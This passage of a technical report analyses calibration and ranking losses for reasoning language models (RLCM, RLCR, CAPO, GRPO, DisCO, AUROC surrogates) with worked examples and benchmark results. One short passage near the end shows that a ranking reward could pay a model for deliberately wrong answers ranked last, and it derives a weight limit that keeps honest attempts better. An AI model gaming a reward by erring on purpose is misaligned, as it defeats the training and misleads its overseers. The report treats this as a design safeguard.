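| Brier, final answer | 56.4% | 0.200 | 49.6% | 0.224 | 36.6% | 0.317 |
| Margin, final answer | 52.6% | 0.126 | 45.6% | 0.122 | 32.8% | 0.201 |
| Brier, every cut | 54.9% | 0.100 | 49.3% | 0.064 | 35.0% | 0.171 |
| Margin, every cut (RLCM) | 56.0% | 0.068 | 49.2% | 0.061 | 36.0% | 0.123 |

Supervising the intermediate steps reduced ECE more than comparing them did. Moving the Brier reward from the final answer to every cut reduced ECE by 0.10 to 0.16, and then replacing that reward with the margin reduced it by another 0.003 to 0.048.

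RLCM's results also omit AUROC, but they include a test that depends on ranking. The model answers each question several times, and each answer's vote is weighted by its confidence. Switching from a simple majority vote to this weighted vote raised RLCM's accuracy from 73.3% to 74.8% and the correctness-only model's from 71.9% to 72.3%, but lowered RLCR's from 68.3% to 67.5%. RLCM's confidence was therefore somewhat more useful than the other models' for choosing among answers to the same question.

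Wang, Zuo and colleagues also plot the confidences. RLCM's are widely spread, with a mean of 0.572, while RLCR's cluster near zero, with a mean of 0.230. The RLCR plot is hard to reconcile with their other results. They report that all of RLCR's calibration error came from overconfidence, so its average confidence should equal the sum of its accuracy and its ECE, and that sum is at least 0.57 on every benchmark. The plot is therefore weak evidence of how RLCR behaved in the main tests.

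### What pairs within a question leave out

A pair needs one right and one wrong answer, and many groups of rollouts don't contain both. Groups can be all correct on easy questions or all wrong on very hard ones. When each rollout has a 2% chance of being right, 85% of groups of eight contain no right answer.

The most training signal is lost when the model is confidently and consistently wrong. If all eight rollouts give a wrong answer at a confidence of about 0.95, the ranking loss in Ranking-Aware Calibration and every correctness reward are zero, so these terms do not lower the confidence. Under RLCR, a rollout at 0.90 would receive a reward 0.09 higher than one at 0.95. The corruption term still applies, but it only compares clean images with damaged ones.

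RLCM treats these cases differently because it has a rule for empty sets. If the model could not answer correctly at any cut, $B^+$ is empty and the margin reward is minus the average confidence, so lower confidence raises the reward. If every cut leads to a right answer, higher confidence raises the reward. In both cases the reward no longer compares steps, but it still provides a signal, which a strict comparison would not.

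Pairs within a question also carry no information about which questions are harder. Take an easy question with seven right answers and one wrong, and a hard one with two right and six wrong. Suppose the model's confidences are the following:

| Question | Right answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 7 at 0.60 | 1 at 0.55 |
| Hard | 2 at 0.90 | 6 at 0.85 |

Every pair within a question has a gap of 0.05, so the ranking loss is zero. But across all sixteen answers, the wrong answers to the hard question rank above the right answers to the easy one. Of the 63 pairs of one right and one wrong answer, only 21 are in the correct order, so AUROC is 0.33, worse than chance.

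Conversely, the model in the running example that writes 0.9 for easy questions and 0.3 for hard ones has an AUROC of 0.8125, but it gives the same confidence to all its answers to any one question. Every valid pair is therefore a tie and has a loss of 0.05, as it does for the model that always writes 0.6. A ranking loss within questions does not distinguish these two models, although the first is far more useful.

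The older methods compare different inputs. CONQORD's sum covers responses to different prompts, and the Correctness Ranking Loss pairs different images. The Correctness Ranking Loss ranks images by how often the classifier has labeled them correctly during training, so it can push apart the confidences of an easy and a hard image even when the classifier gets both right in the current pass.

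## Smooth substitutes for AUROC

The hinge is one of several losses that can stand in for AUROC during training. AUROC itself provides almost no gradient, because its slope is zero everywhere except at its jumps, where the slope is undefined. Suppose a right answer has a score of 0.91 and a wrong one has 0.92. Raising the right answer's score to 0.915 leaves the pair in the wrong order, so AUROC does not change. At 0.92 the pair is tied and counts for half a point. Above 0.92 it counts for a full point, and raising the score further has no effect. Gao and Zhou (2012) add in *On the Consistency of AUC Pairwise Optimization* that AUROC is not convex, so optimizing it directly often leads to problems with no known efficient solution.

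The usual way around this is to replace the count of ordered pairs with a smooth or nearly smooth function φ of the score gap. Let $s_i$ be the score of a right answer and $s_j$ the score of a wrong one. Training then minimizes

$$L_\varphi=\frac1{n_+n_-}\sum_{i:\,y_i=1}\;\sum_{j:\,y_j=0}\varphi(s_i-s_j)$$

The surrogate function φ should be large when the gap $t=s_i-s_j$ is negative and small when it is positive. Three common choices are the exponential loss $e^{-t}$, the logistic loss $\ln(1+e^{-t})$ and the hinge loss $\max(0,1-t)$. The scores can be any real numbers, such as log-odds or log-probabilities.

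The three losses differ most on badly misordered pairs. At a gap of −3, the exponential loss has a slope of about −20, compared with −0.95 for the logistic loss and −1 for the hinge loss. A single wrong answer with a very high score can therefore dominate training under the exponential loss, which is a problem if the checker marked that answer wrong by mistake.

### When a lower loss means a better ranking

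A surrogate is useful only if reducing it eventually improves AUROC. Gao and Zhou call a surrogate consistent with AUROC if, for every distribution of examples, any sequence of scoring functions whose surrogate loss approaches its lowest possible value also has an AUROC that approaches its highest. Ranking examples by their true chance of being correct gives the highest AUROC.

Gao and Zhou's sufficient condition for consistency is that $\varphi$ is convex, differentiable and non-increasing, with $\varphi'(0)<0$. The last part means that separating a tied pair in the correct order always lowers its loss. The exponential and logistic losses meet the condition. The hinge loss does not, because it isn't differentiable at $t=1$, and Gao and Zhou also prove that it is inconsistent.

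Their proof uses three examples, illustrated here by equally common questions with chances of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.7 of being answered correctly. For any two of them, the hinge loss is lowest when the scores are exactly 1 apart, but three scores cannot all be 1 apart. The total loss over all pairs is lowest when the questions with chances of 0.4 and 0.5 get the same score.

| Chance of being correct | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.7 | AUROC |
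|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best scores under hinge loss | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.612 |
| Best scores under logistic loss | 0 | 0.41 | 1.25 | 0.634 |

Raising only the middle question's score would shrink its gap to the top score below 1, which would add twice as much hinge loss as it removed. Raising the top score as well keeps that gap at 1 but increases the loss when the weakest question is answered correctly and the strongest is not. The tie therefore remains even with unlimited data, though in this example it lowers AUROC by only about 0.02.

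In principle, the inconsistency also affects hinge margins on stated confidence, but it is easy to fix. Either squaring the hinge loss or rounding off the hinge's corner, even slightly, restores consistency.

The logistic loss avoids the conflict because its best gap for a pair is the difference between their log-odds of being correct:

$$s-s'=\ln\frac{p}{1-p}-\ln\frac{p'}{1-p'}$$

These differences are additive, so one set of scores, the log-odds plus an arbitrary constant, is optimal for every pair at once. A logistic ranking loss therefore recovers the true probabilities up to a single shift in log-odds, if the scores can take any values and data is unlimited. The exponential loss recovers half the log-odds, again up to a shift.

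The choice of loss matters less when every example is certainly right or certainly wrong, which Gao and Zhou call the realizable setting. The hinge loss is also consistent in this setting. With the logistic loss, each tied or misordered pair has a loss of at least $\ln2\approx0.69$, so AUROC falls short of 1 by at most the average loss divided by 0.69. For example, an average loss of 0.069 guarantees an AUROC of at least 0.9.

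### GRPO as a linear surrogate

Wang, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration-Aware Policy Optimization for Reasoning LLMs*, use this theory to explain a problem they observed with GRPO. As training raised a model's accuracy on mathematics, its likelihoods became worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. Their score for a response $o$ is the average log-probability of its tokens,

$$s(o)=\frac1{|o|}\sum_{t=1}^{|o|}\log\pi(o_t\mid o_{<t})$$

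where π here is the model's probability for the next token and $|o|$ is the number of tokens. Perplexity is $e^{-s}$, so a high score means low perplexity. The model does not write a confidence at all.

They run GRPO without dividing by the standard deviation, so a rollout's advantage is its reward minus the group's mean reward $\bar y$. With $G$ rollouts, a little algebra turns the advantages into comparisons between pairs:

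$$\sum_{i=1}^{G}(y_i-\bar y)\,s_i=\frac1G\sum_{i<j}(y_i-y_j)(s_i-s_j)$$

Pairs in which both answers are right or both are wrong contribute nothing, and each remaining pair contributes the right answer's score minus the wrong one's. Suppose two right answers score −0.30 and −0.60, and two wrong ones score −0.25 and −0.90. The four gaps are −0.05, 0.60, −0.35 and 0.30, and both sides of the equation equal 0.125. If the rollouts are held fixed, a GRPO step increases the average gap, which is equivalent to reducing the surrogate $\varphi(t)=-t$.

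Wang, Lou and colleagues use the theory of U-statistics to move from a group to a random pair. A U-statistic is the average of a function over all pairs (or larger sets) drawn from a sample. When the average is over pairs, its expected value equals the function's expected value for one random pair. *Demystifying Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) also treats GRPO's gradient as a U-statistic. *U-Statistics-Powered LLM Reasoning* (2026) explains that the pairs arise because GRPO compares each rollout with the mean of the others.

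*DisCO* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2025) had already connected GRPO to AUROC. It showed that GRPO increases a score gap between right and wrong answers, multiplied by a weight that depends on the question's success rate $p$. The weight is $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ if GRPO divides by the standard deviation and $p(1-p)$ if it doesn't. A question with a 10% success rate therefore gets 60% of the weight of one with a 50% success rate in the first case, and 36% in the second.

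Wang, Lou and colleagues scale the scores to prove that the linear surrogate is inconsistent. If the average gap is positive, doubling every score doubles the gap and lowers the loss, but leaves the order unchanged. Repeated doubling therefore sends the loss towards minus infinity without changing AUROC.

Their proof is correct, but it shows that the condition they cite needs another assumption. The function $-t$ is convex, differentiable and decreasing, with slope −1 at zero, so it satisfies Gao and Zhou's condition as stated. However, Gao and Zhou's proof of the condition assumes that some scoring function achieves the lowest loss, and for $-t$ there is no lowest loss. The logistic loss is safe in both settings above, because log-odds minimize it when outcomes are uncertain and the ln 2 bound covers the realizable case.

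In practice, the linear loss can favor a change that fixes no misordered pairs over one that fixes them all. In the four rollouts, training could lower one wrong answer from −0.90 to −1.50 or the other from −0.25 to −0.65. The first change leaves AUROC at 0.5, while the second puts every pair in order and raises AUROC to 1. The linear loss favors the first change because it raises the average gap to 0.425, compared with 0.325 for the second. The logistic loss, with gaps divided by 0.5, favors the second change, with a loss of 0.44 compared with 0.52 for the first.

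### Rollouts that change as the model learns

The argument about GRPO assumes that the sampled rollouts are fixed. But in reinforcement learning, each update also changes the responses the model samples next, which changes what the training optimizes over many steps.

Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, derive the training objective for rewards of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. If rollouts come from the current model, the objective of REINFORCE, the basic policy-gradient method, is the probability $p$ of a correct answer. Subtracting the group's mean reward only rescales the expected gradient. Also dividing by the standard deviation changes the objective to approximately $2\arcsin\sqrt p$, which still increases with $p$. Both objectives are bounded and reach their maximum when every answer is correct.

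Suppose, for example, that a question has only two possible responses, a right one with probability $p$ and a wrong one with probability $1-p$. If each response's score is its total log-probability, the gap between the two scores is $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$. In a fixed dataset with equal numbers of both responses, half of all random pairs contain one of each, so the linear loss keeps pushing the gap wider at the same rate. With fresh rollouts, the share of such pairs is $2p(1-p)$, which falls from 0.5 at $p=0.5$ to 0.18 at $p=0.9$ and 0.02 at $p=0.99$, so the push weakens as the model improves.

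Both descriptions give the same gradient at the moment of sampling, up to a constant. They disagree about where training leads. Consistency concerns what happens as a surrogate approaches its lowest value on a fixed distribution, and GRPO is not minimizing the linear surrogate on a fixed distribution. The scaling argument also requires scores that can grow freely, whereas a model's probabilities must add up to 1. (The match with Davis and Recht's objective is not exact for Wang, Lou and colleagues' setup either, because dividing by response length changes the weight of each response.)

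The theorem therefore shows that GRPO is not guaranteed to improve AUROC, but it does not show that GRPO must make it worse. In the two-response example, raising $p$ above one half ranks the right response above the wrong one, so improving accuracy also improves the ranking.

Accuracy can also rise without improving AUROC within a question. Suppose a model has ten ways of writing the right answer, each with probability 0.06, and one wrong response with probability 0.40. Its accuracy is 60%, but every right response is less likely than the wrong one, so AUROC within the question is zero. Raising each right response to 0.07 and lowering the wrong one to 0.30 increases accuracy to 70% and leaves AUROC at zero. A reward for correctness alone depends on the total probability of right responses, not on how that probability is divided among them.

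The evidence that GRPO damages ranking is therefore mainly experimental. Wang, Lou and colleagues found that average AUROC on two sets of competition problems fell steadily during GRPO training. They suggest that the model overfits easy examples and concentrates its probability on fewer responses, which lowers perplexity for right and wrong answers alike. This explanation is plausible, but it does not follow from the surrogate argument.

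### CAPO's logistic weights

Calibration-Aware Policy Optimization (CAPO), their replacement for GRPO, uses the logistic loss

$$\varphi_\tau(t)=\ln\bigl(1+e^{-t/\tau}\bigr)$$

where the temperature τ sets how large a gap has to be before the pair stops mattering. Differentiating the loss gives each rollout a weight, which takes the place of GRPO's advantage. With $\sigma(x)=1/(1+e^{-x})$, and leaving out the common factor $1/\tau$, the weights are

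$$A_i=\begin{cases}\displaystyle\sum_{j:\,y_j=0}\sigma\!\left(\frac{s_j-s_i}{\tau}\right)&\text{if answer } i \text{ is right}\\[3ex]\displaystyle-\sum_{j:\,y_j=1}\sigma\!\left(\frac{s_i-s_j}{\tau}\right)&\text{if answer } i \text{ is wrong}\end{cases}$$

Each term is above one half if the pair is in the wrong order and below one half if it is in the right order. In the example, with τ = 0.5, the right answer at −0.30 is slightly behind the wrong answer at −0.25, which contributes σ(0.1) = 0.525 to its weight. It is well ahead of the wrong answer at −0.90, which contributes σ(−1.2) = 0.231, for a total weight of 0.76. The table gives all four weights and their limits as τ becomes very small or very large.

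| Rollout | Score | GRPO without the division | CAPO, τ near 0 | CAPO, τ = 0.5 | CAPO, very large τ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | −0.30 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.76 | 1 |
| Right | −0.60 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.02 | 1 |
| Wrong | −0.25 | −0.5 | −2 | −1.19 | −1 |
| Wrong | −0.90 | −0.5 | 0 | −0.59 | −1 |

GRPO pushes both right answers up equally and both wrong answers down equally. CAPO pushes hardest on the wrong answer that was most likely under the model, and pushes the less likely right answer harder than the more likely one. As τ approaches zero, each rollout's weight approaches the number of misordered pairs that include it. As τ grows, every pair counts equally and the weights become proportional to GRPO's.

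CAPO always gives right answers positive weights and wrong answers negative ones, so it still trains the model to answer correctly. This probably explains how it can improve ranking without a separate reward for accuracy. Like other methods that compare rollouts within a question, it provides no signal when the rollouts are all right or all wrong.

CAPO also treats the rollouts as fixed. It computes its weights by differentiating the scores of responses already sampled, without accounting for how the update changes which responses the model will produce. The weights therefore give an exact gradient for the current batch, but not for the AUROC surrogate of a model that generates its own data, so Gao and Zhou's guarantee doesn't carry over to the full training process. Wang, Lou and colleagues acknowledge that placing the weights in GRPO's usual clipped objective, which limits the size of each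 update, adds another approximation.

The logistic and hinge losses are both consistent in this application, because the checker's mark is fixed once the full response is known, which is the realizable setting. The practical advantage of the logistic loss is that its weights change smoothly and stay bounded.

Li and colleagues used the same connection with AUROC for a different purpose. The basic version of DisCO keeps the linear surrogate and removes the weight on question difficulty. The full version puts more weight on wrong answers with high scores, through the objective

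$$-\tau\ln\left(\frac1{n_-}\sum_{j:\,y_j=0}e^{(s_j-s_i)/\tau}\right)$$

for each right answer $i$. In the example with τ = 0.5, the wrong answer at −0.25 would receive 79% of the downward push and the one at −0.90 would receive 21%. But with log-probability scores Li and colleagues used τ = 10, at which the shares are 52% and 48%, nearly the same as under the linear loss. This version still raised a 1.5-billion-parameter model's average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks to 53.3%, compared with 45.7% for GRPO. DisCO also removed clipping and changed how it limits each update, so the loss is only part of the explanation. Li and colleagues report accuracy and not calibration, so their results show that a nearly linear surrogate can work well for accuracy without showing how it affects ranking.

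### Masking suspect rollouts

CAPO puts its largest weights on high-probability wrong answers and low-probability right ones, where the checker's mark may also be misleading. A solution marked wrong can be sound until a small slip at the end, or one marked right can reach the correct number by faulty reasoning. Wang, Lou and colleagues try to remove such cases with a mask based on the reference model, the model before reinforcement learning.

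The mask gives a weight of zero to two kinds of rollout:

- right answers with a reference perplexity above 2.5, on the assumption that they are lucky guesses
- wrong answers with a reference perplexity below 1.05, on the assumption that their reasoning was nearly correct

A perplexity of 2.5 corresponds to a typical token probability of 40%, and 1.05 to about 95%. Wang, Lou and colleagues say the two thresholds roughly match the upper and lower quartiles of reference perplexity, so the mask could remove a substantial share of the data. The four rollouts in the example have perplexities from 1.28 to 2.46, so the mask would keep them all if the reference model gave them those same values.

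The second rule could exempt the errors that confidence training most needs to correct. A wrong answer to which the base model assigned near-certainty may be a near miss, but it may also be a misconception, and the mask exempts both.

As the formula is written, masking a rollout sets its weight to zero but leaves it in the sums used to compute the other rollouts' weights. If the wrong answer at −0.25 were masked, its weight would change from −1.19 to zero, but the right answers would keep their weights of 0.76 and 1.02, which partly depend on it. Training would then make the right answers more likely without directly making that wrong answer less likely.

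### Results on mathematics

Wang, Lou and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math models with 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters on 20,000 problems, using eight rollouts per problem. They set τ to 0.6 for the smaller model and 0.5 for the larger. They tested on AIME 2024, AIME 2025, MATH-500, AMC 2023, Minerva and OlympiadBench. The comparison included GRPO, GSPO (a variant of GRPO that limits updates for whole responses) and three methods meant to correct GRPO's overconfidence.

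CAPO had a higher AUROC than GRPO and GSPO on all six benchmarks. The largest reported improvements were on AIME 2025, where AUROC rose from 0.63 to 0.78 for the 1.5B model and from 0.54 to 0.79 for the 7B model. During training, AUROC on the two AIME sets rose under CAPO and fell under GRPO and GSPO. CAPO's accuracy was close to GRPO's or better, and it had the highest accuracy on both AIME sets and Minerva. SimKO, one of the other methods, was less accurate than GRPO by about 12 points on AMC 2023 and 7.7 points on AIME 2024.

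The size of the AIME improvement is less certain than its direction. AIME 2025 has 30 problems, and AUROC within a question is defined only if the sampled answers include both right and wrong ones. If only one of 16 responses is right, that question's AUROC depends entirely on where that response ranks. Training also changes which problems have mixed results, so two models' averages may cover partly different problems. The agreement across six benchmarks and two model sizes is stronger evidence than either AIME number.

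Better scores also helped in combining answers. Wang, Lou and colleagues sampled 16 responses to each AIME problem, grouped those with the same final answer, added up $e^{s}$ within each group, and chose the answer with the highest total.

| Method | 1.5B: accuracy | 7B: accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 20.33% | 33.33% |
| GSPO | 20.00% | 32.21% |
| CoDaPO | 21.67% | 31.66% |
| CDE | 16.67% | 31.66% |
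| SimKO | 11.67% | 23.33% |
| CAPO | 25.33% | 38.33% |

CAPO led GRPO by five points at both sizes, or three of the 60 problems in the two AIME sets combined. A correct answer can also win this vote because the model gives it often, even if the model's likelihoods rank the responses poorly, so the result reflects more than discrimination.

The ablations separate the effects of the mask and the logistic weights fairly well. Adding the mask to GRPO did not improve AUROC, so the mask alone cannot explain CAPO's better ranking. Removing it from CAPO made the model's outputs steadily more random, and accuracy stopped improving early or declined. The weights may contribute to this randomness, because they make likely wrong answers less likely and unlikely right answers more likely, and both changes spread out the model's probabilities. Neither changing τ among 0.4, 0.6 and 1.0 nor tightening the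 two mask thresholds from 1.05 and 2.5 to 1.25 and 2.1 had much effect.

### From perplexity to stated confidence

CAPO's score is a mean log-probability, not a probability of being correct. A score of −0.30 corresponds to a typical token probability of 74%, but answers with that score could be right far more or far less than 74% of the time. Wang, Lou and colleagues therefore do not report ECE or any other measure of agreement between confidence and accuracy, and what they call improved calibration is improved discrimination. A user would need a separate rule, fitted on answers with known correctness, to turn the score into a usable confidence.

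Such a rule also requires scores to be comparable between questions. CAPO's loss does not train for this, and neither do other losses on pairs within a question. The AUROC results do not measure it either, because Wang, Lou and colleagues compute AUROC for each question and then average. A value of 0.79 on this measure is not comparable with the AUROCs reported for RLCR, which pool answers to different questions.

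One of their tests compares confidence across questions. They applied a single perplexity threshold to all the answers in each benchmark and measured the accuracy of those with perplexity below the threshold, which are the more confident ones. CAPO had higher accuracy than GRPO at the same coverage, even though the two models had similar accuracy overall. CAPO's training within questions therefore seems to have helped between questions too, at least in mathematics, the only domain used for training and testing. Wang, Lou and colleagues leave logic puzzles, commonsense reasoning and open-domain questions for later work.

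The logistic loss could also directly train a confidence meant for users if that confidence is differentiable, as CREDO's two-token readout is. CREDO's score $z_H-z_L$ is the log-odds of its confidence, which a logistic ranking loss recovers up to a constant. Comparing answers to different questions would train the differences in log-odds, and a proper scoring rule could determine the constant.

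## Whether constant confidence survives a ranking term

If a model gives every answer the same confidence, whether a ranking term can change this depends on how much reward one answer gains when its confidence changes and the others stay the same. The calculation below is original to this report and uses a simplified reward.

### The gain from leaving the shared number

In a batch of $N$ answers to many questions, with a share π of them correct, a ranking term can give each correct answer one point for every incorrect answer ranked below it, and each incorrect answer one point for every correct answer ranked above it. A tie is worth half a point. The points in the batch total twice the number of correctly ordered pairs, so each answer's points measure its contribution to AUROC.

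Suppose every answer has the same confidence. A correct answer then has $N(1-\pi)/2$ points and an incorrect one has $N\pi/2$. If one answer moves just above the others, it gains $N(1-\pi)/2$ points if it is correct and loses $N\pi/2$ if it is wrong. For an answer with a chance $p$ of being correct, the expected gain is

$$p\,\frac{N(1-\pi)}2-(1-p)\,\frac{N\pi}2=\frac{N(p-\pi)}2$$

Moving just below the others gains the same amount with the opposite sign.

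In the running example, 100 answers all have a confidence of 0.6. Raising the confidence of an easy answer gains 20 points if the answer is correct and loses 30 if it is wrong, for an average gain of 0.9 × 20 − 0.1 × 30 = 15. Lowering the confidence of a hard answer gains an average of 0.7 × 30 − 0.3 × 20 = 15. Constant confidence is therefore unstable, because changing the confidence of any single answer in this way raises its expected score. It would be stable only if the model could not tell its answers apart, so that $p=\pi$ for all of them.

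The squared error in RLCR also makes the constant unstable, and under the same condition, since informed confidence earns Var(*p*) more. The ranking term changes the size of the gain. Dividing the points by $N$ puts the two rewards on a similar scale:

| Chances of success | RLCR: gain from stating them | RLCR: gain from a step of 0.01 | Ranking: gain from any step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.3 | 0.09 | 0.0059 | 0.15 |
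| 0.65 and 0.55 | 0.0025 | 0.0009 | 0.025 |

The ranking gain shrinks only in proportion to the gap between the groups, and a step to 0.61 gives the same gain as a step to 0.99.

This doesn't make the signal itself cleaner, because the points also depend on whether the answer turns out to be correct. For small steps, the ratio of average gain to random variation is $(p-\pi)/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ under both rewards, which is only about 0.1 at $p=0.65$. The advantage is relative to the rest of the reward. A gain of 0.0009 is almost undetectable next to a correctness reward that varies by a full point between rollouts, and a gain of 0.025 is easier to detect.

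But the points cannot replace the correctness reward, because in the example a deliberate error ranked last earns 60 points, while a correct answer ranked first earns only 40. Suppose the total reward is $y$ plus a weight $w$ times the points divided by $N$. A deliberate error ranked last earns $w\pi$, and an honest attempt ranked last earns $p+(1-p)w\pi$. The honest attempt is better whenever $w$ is below $1/\pi$, so any weight up to 1 is safe.

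### Where each answer belongs

Trained models usually bunch on a few values, so the argument has to cover partial collapse too. Let $n_c$ be the number of other answers at confidence $c$, and $\eta(c)$ the share of them that are correct. If an answer with chance $p$ moves from below this group to above it, its expected gain is

$$n_c\,\bigl(p-\eta(c)\bigr)$$

Raising an answer's confidence increases the expected reward as long as the answer is more likely to be correct than the answers it passes in the ranking. Let $p$ be the probability that the answer is correct, and $\eta(c)$ the probability that an answer with confidence $c$ is correct. If $\eta(c)$ rises with $c$, the best confidence is where $\eta(c)=p$.

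Suppose the model writes 0.9 beside all 50 easy answers and 30 of the hard ones, and 0.3 beside the other 20 hard ones. Of the answers at 0.9, 67.5% are correct. Lowering the confidence on one hard answer in that group to below 0.9 gains 80 × (0.675 − 0.3)/2 = 15 points, and raising it on one easy answer to above 0.9 gains 80 × (0.9 − 0.675)/2 = 9. Once the easy and hard answers are fully separated, changing the confidence on an answer of either kind gains nothing.

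The condition $\eta(c)=p$ fixes only the order of the confidences, so 0.52 for easy answers and 0.51 for hard ones satisfy it as well as 0.9 and 0.3 do. But if the confidences are also calibrated, then $\eta(c)=c$, and therefore $c=p$. Menon, Jiang and colleagues (2012), in *Predicting accurate probabilities with a ranking loss*, prove more generally that a calibrated model that ranks as well as possible must output the true probabilities.

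### Averaging by class moves the breaking point

A small change in the bookkeeping can bring the constant back. It is natural to turn each count into a share, so that a correct answer earns the share of incorrect answers below it and an incorrect one earns the share of correct answers above it. Every reward then lies between 0 and 1. From a tie, moving up gains one half if the answer is correct and loses one half if it is wrong, and the expected gain is

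$$\frac p2-\frac{1-p}2=p-\frac12$$

The breaking point is now one half instead of the base rate. In the running example this does little harm, because easy answers still gain by moving up (0.4) and hard ones by moving down (0.2). On an easier set it matters a great deal. Suppose half the answers have a 0.9 chance and half have 0.6, so that π is 0.75. Counting pairs, the weaker answers gain by moving down. With shares, both kinds gain by moving up, and they can do so until they reach a confidence of 1. There the weaker answers would lose 0.1 by moving down, so a constant confidence of 1 survives. (If every chance is below one half, a constant of 0 survives in the same way.)

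This happens because the two classes differ in size. With 75 correct and 25 incorrect answers, a correct answer gains 1/25 for each incorrect answer it ranks above, while an incorrect answer loses only 1/75 for each correct answer it ranks above. Dividing both counts by the same number avoids the problem.

### Pairs from one question

If pairs are formed only within a question, π in the formula becomes that question's success rate $\pi_q$, and the gain from moving one answer out of a tie among $G$ rollouts is $G(p-\pi_q)/2$. A model that knows only how hard the question is has $p=\pi_q$ for every rollout, so the gain is zero. A single constant confidence for the whole dataset therefore survives the ranking term, even if the model can tell easy questions from hard ones.

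The gain returns if the model can recognize weak reasoning. With eight rollouts and a success rate of one half, an answer that the model can tell has a 0.8 chance of being correct gains 8 × 0.3/2 = 1.2 points by moving up. Cui and colleagues defend comparing answers to the same question because this holds difficulty roughly constant and so isolates the quality of the solution.

Comparing across a whole batch has the opposite bias. Cui and colleagues train on batches of 512 responses with eight rollouts per question, so each response could be compared with 511 others, only seven of which answer the same question. If a loss weighted all these comparisons equally, about 1.4% would be within a question, and the model could do well mainly by learning which questions are hard. A user needs this to decide which questions to pass to a person, but to choose among several answers to one question, they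 would have to give extra weight to pairs within that question. Rodriguez and Rohrbach's training method, as its name indicates, compares across questions.

### The model has to try another number

The argument so far shows how the reward would change if an answer's stated confidence moved away from 0.6. If the model always writes 0.6, reinforcement learning has no such changes to reinforce. If it writes another number 1% of the time, about 8% of groups of eight rollouts contain at least one exception. GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward, but this does not cancel the gain in these groups, because the exception is compared with rollouts for the same question that stayed at 0.6.

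The ranking term can reward a change in confidence even when the new number is far from the answer's chance of being correct. Suppose the model writes 0.9 beside every answer, as untrained models nearly do. For a hard answer with a 0.3 chance of being correct, writing 0.89 instead raises the expected reward by 0.15 under the ranking term but by only 0.012 under RLCR. RLCR's larger gains require numbers near 0.3, which the model may almost never write. The ranking term therefore partly offsets the sampling problem that Wang, Luo and colleagues identified.

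When the confidence is differentiable, as in CREDO's readout, sampling isn't needed. If every answer has the same confidence, every pair is inside the hinge loss's margin, and the pushes on an answer's confidence from all its pairs add up to $N(p-\pi)$ on average. The loss therefore raises confidence in easy answers and lowers it in hard ones from the first step, if the inputs to the readout differ enough for the model to separate them.

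### The cost of a margin

A hinge loss alone doesn't determine the overall level of confidence. In the running example with a margin of 0.05, the average loss is lowest whenever confidence is exactly 0.05 higher on the easy answers than on the hard ones. Confidence on the easy and hard answers could end at 0.625 and 0.575, with an ECE of 0.275, or at 0.95 and 0.90, with an ECE of 0.325. This may be why the ranking term that Cui and colleagues tested had no consistent effect on ECE by itself.

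A scoring rule can fix the level, but the two terms then compete. Let the model minimize

$$\text{Brier}+\frac{\lambda}{n_+n_-}\sum_{i:\,y_i=1}\;\sum_{j:\,y_j=0}\max\bigl(0,\;m-(c_i-c_j)\bigr)$$

with $\lambda=0.1$. Of the 2,400 pairs in the running example, 1,575 match a correct easy answer with an incorrect hard one, and widening the gap reduces their loss. Another 75 match a correct hard answer with an incorrect easy one, and widening the gap increases theirs. The remaining pairs are ties within a group, which the gap does not affect.

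With a margin of 1, no gap between two confidences is ever wide enough to stop the push. Widening the gap by a small amount lowers the average hinge loss by 1,500/2,400 = 0.625 times that amount. The Brier score resists, and the two balance when each confidence is 0.1 × 0.625 = 0.0625 beyond its true value. The model states 0.9625 for easy answers and 0.2375 for hard ones, so ECE rises from zero to 0.0625 and AUROC doesn't change. For any mix of questions, a margin of 1 leads to

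$$c=p+\frac{\lambda\,(p-\pi)}{2\pi(1-\pi)}$$

until the confidence reaches 0 or 1. Each confidence is pushed away from the base rate, here by 21% of its distance.

With a margin of 0.5, the 1,575 pairs have no loss because the true gap of 0.6 exceeds the margin. Only the 75 reversed pairs still have a loss, and they bring the confidences together by 0.003 each.

| Margin | λ | Easy | Hard | ECE | Brier | AUROC |
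|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0.900 | 0.300 | 0 | 0.150 | 0.8125 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.897 | 0.303 | 0.003 | 0.150 | 0.8125 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.9625 | 0.2375 | 0.0625 | 0.154 | 0.8125 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.869 | 0.331 | 0.031 | 0.151 | 0.8125 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.200 | 0.200 | 0.8125 |

The last row shows a model that reports only 0 or 1 as its confidence. Its Brier score is still better than the 0.240 from constant confidence, but its confidence values have lost most of their information.

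None of the settings improves AUROC, because the model already separates everything it can. The hinge loss does strengthen the push toward that separation during training. At the constant 0.6, a weight of 0.1 adds 21% to the push from the Brier score. This help ends when the gap between the two groups reaches the margin, so a margin of 0.05 stops helping sooner than a margin of 0.5, although it distorts the final confidences no more. The ideal margin would be slightly below the true gap, but the designer doesn't know that gap, and it differs from pair to pair.

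A logistic ranking loss on log-odds avoids the conflict if its temperature is 1, because the true probabilities then minimize both it and a proper scoring rule, whatever the weight λ. At a temperature of 0.5, which CAPO uses for log-probabilities in its larger model, log-odds differences half the true size would minimize the loss.

### Older work in search and advertising

Search and advertising systems faced this trade-off long before language models did. An ad with a 2% chance of a click at $1 per click is worth less to the seller than one with a 1% chance at $3, so the system needs accurate probabilities as well as a good ranking of which ads are most likely to be clicked.

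In *Combined regression and ranking*, Sculley (2010) minimized a weighted sum of a regression loss and a pairwise ranking loss. According to Menon and colleagues, this generally ranked no worse than a ranking loss alone and sometimes improved the regression. Sculley found that the regression improved for rare events, where the ranking constraints added useful information. *Regression Compatible Listwise Objectives for Calibrated Ranking with Binary Relevance* (2022) argues that the two losses are not necessarily compatible in a weighted sum, and proposes a ranking loss provably aligned with the regression loss. On YouTube Search, this loss improved both the ranking and the click predictions of the model in use.

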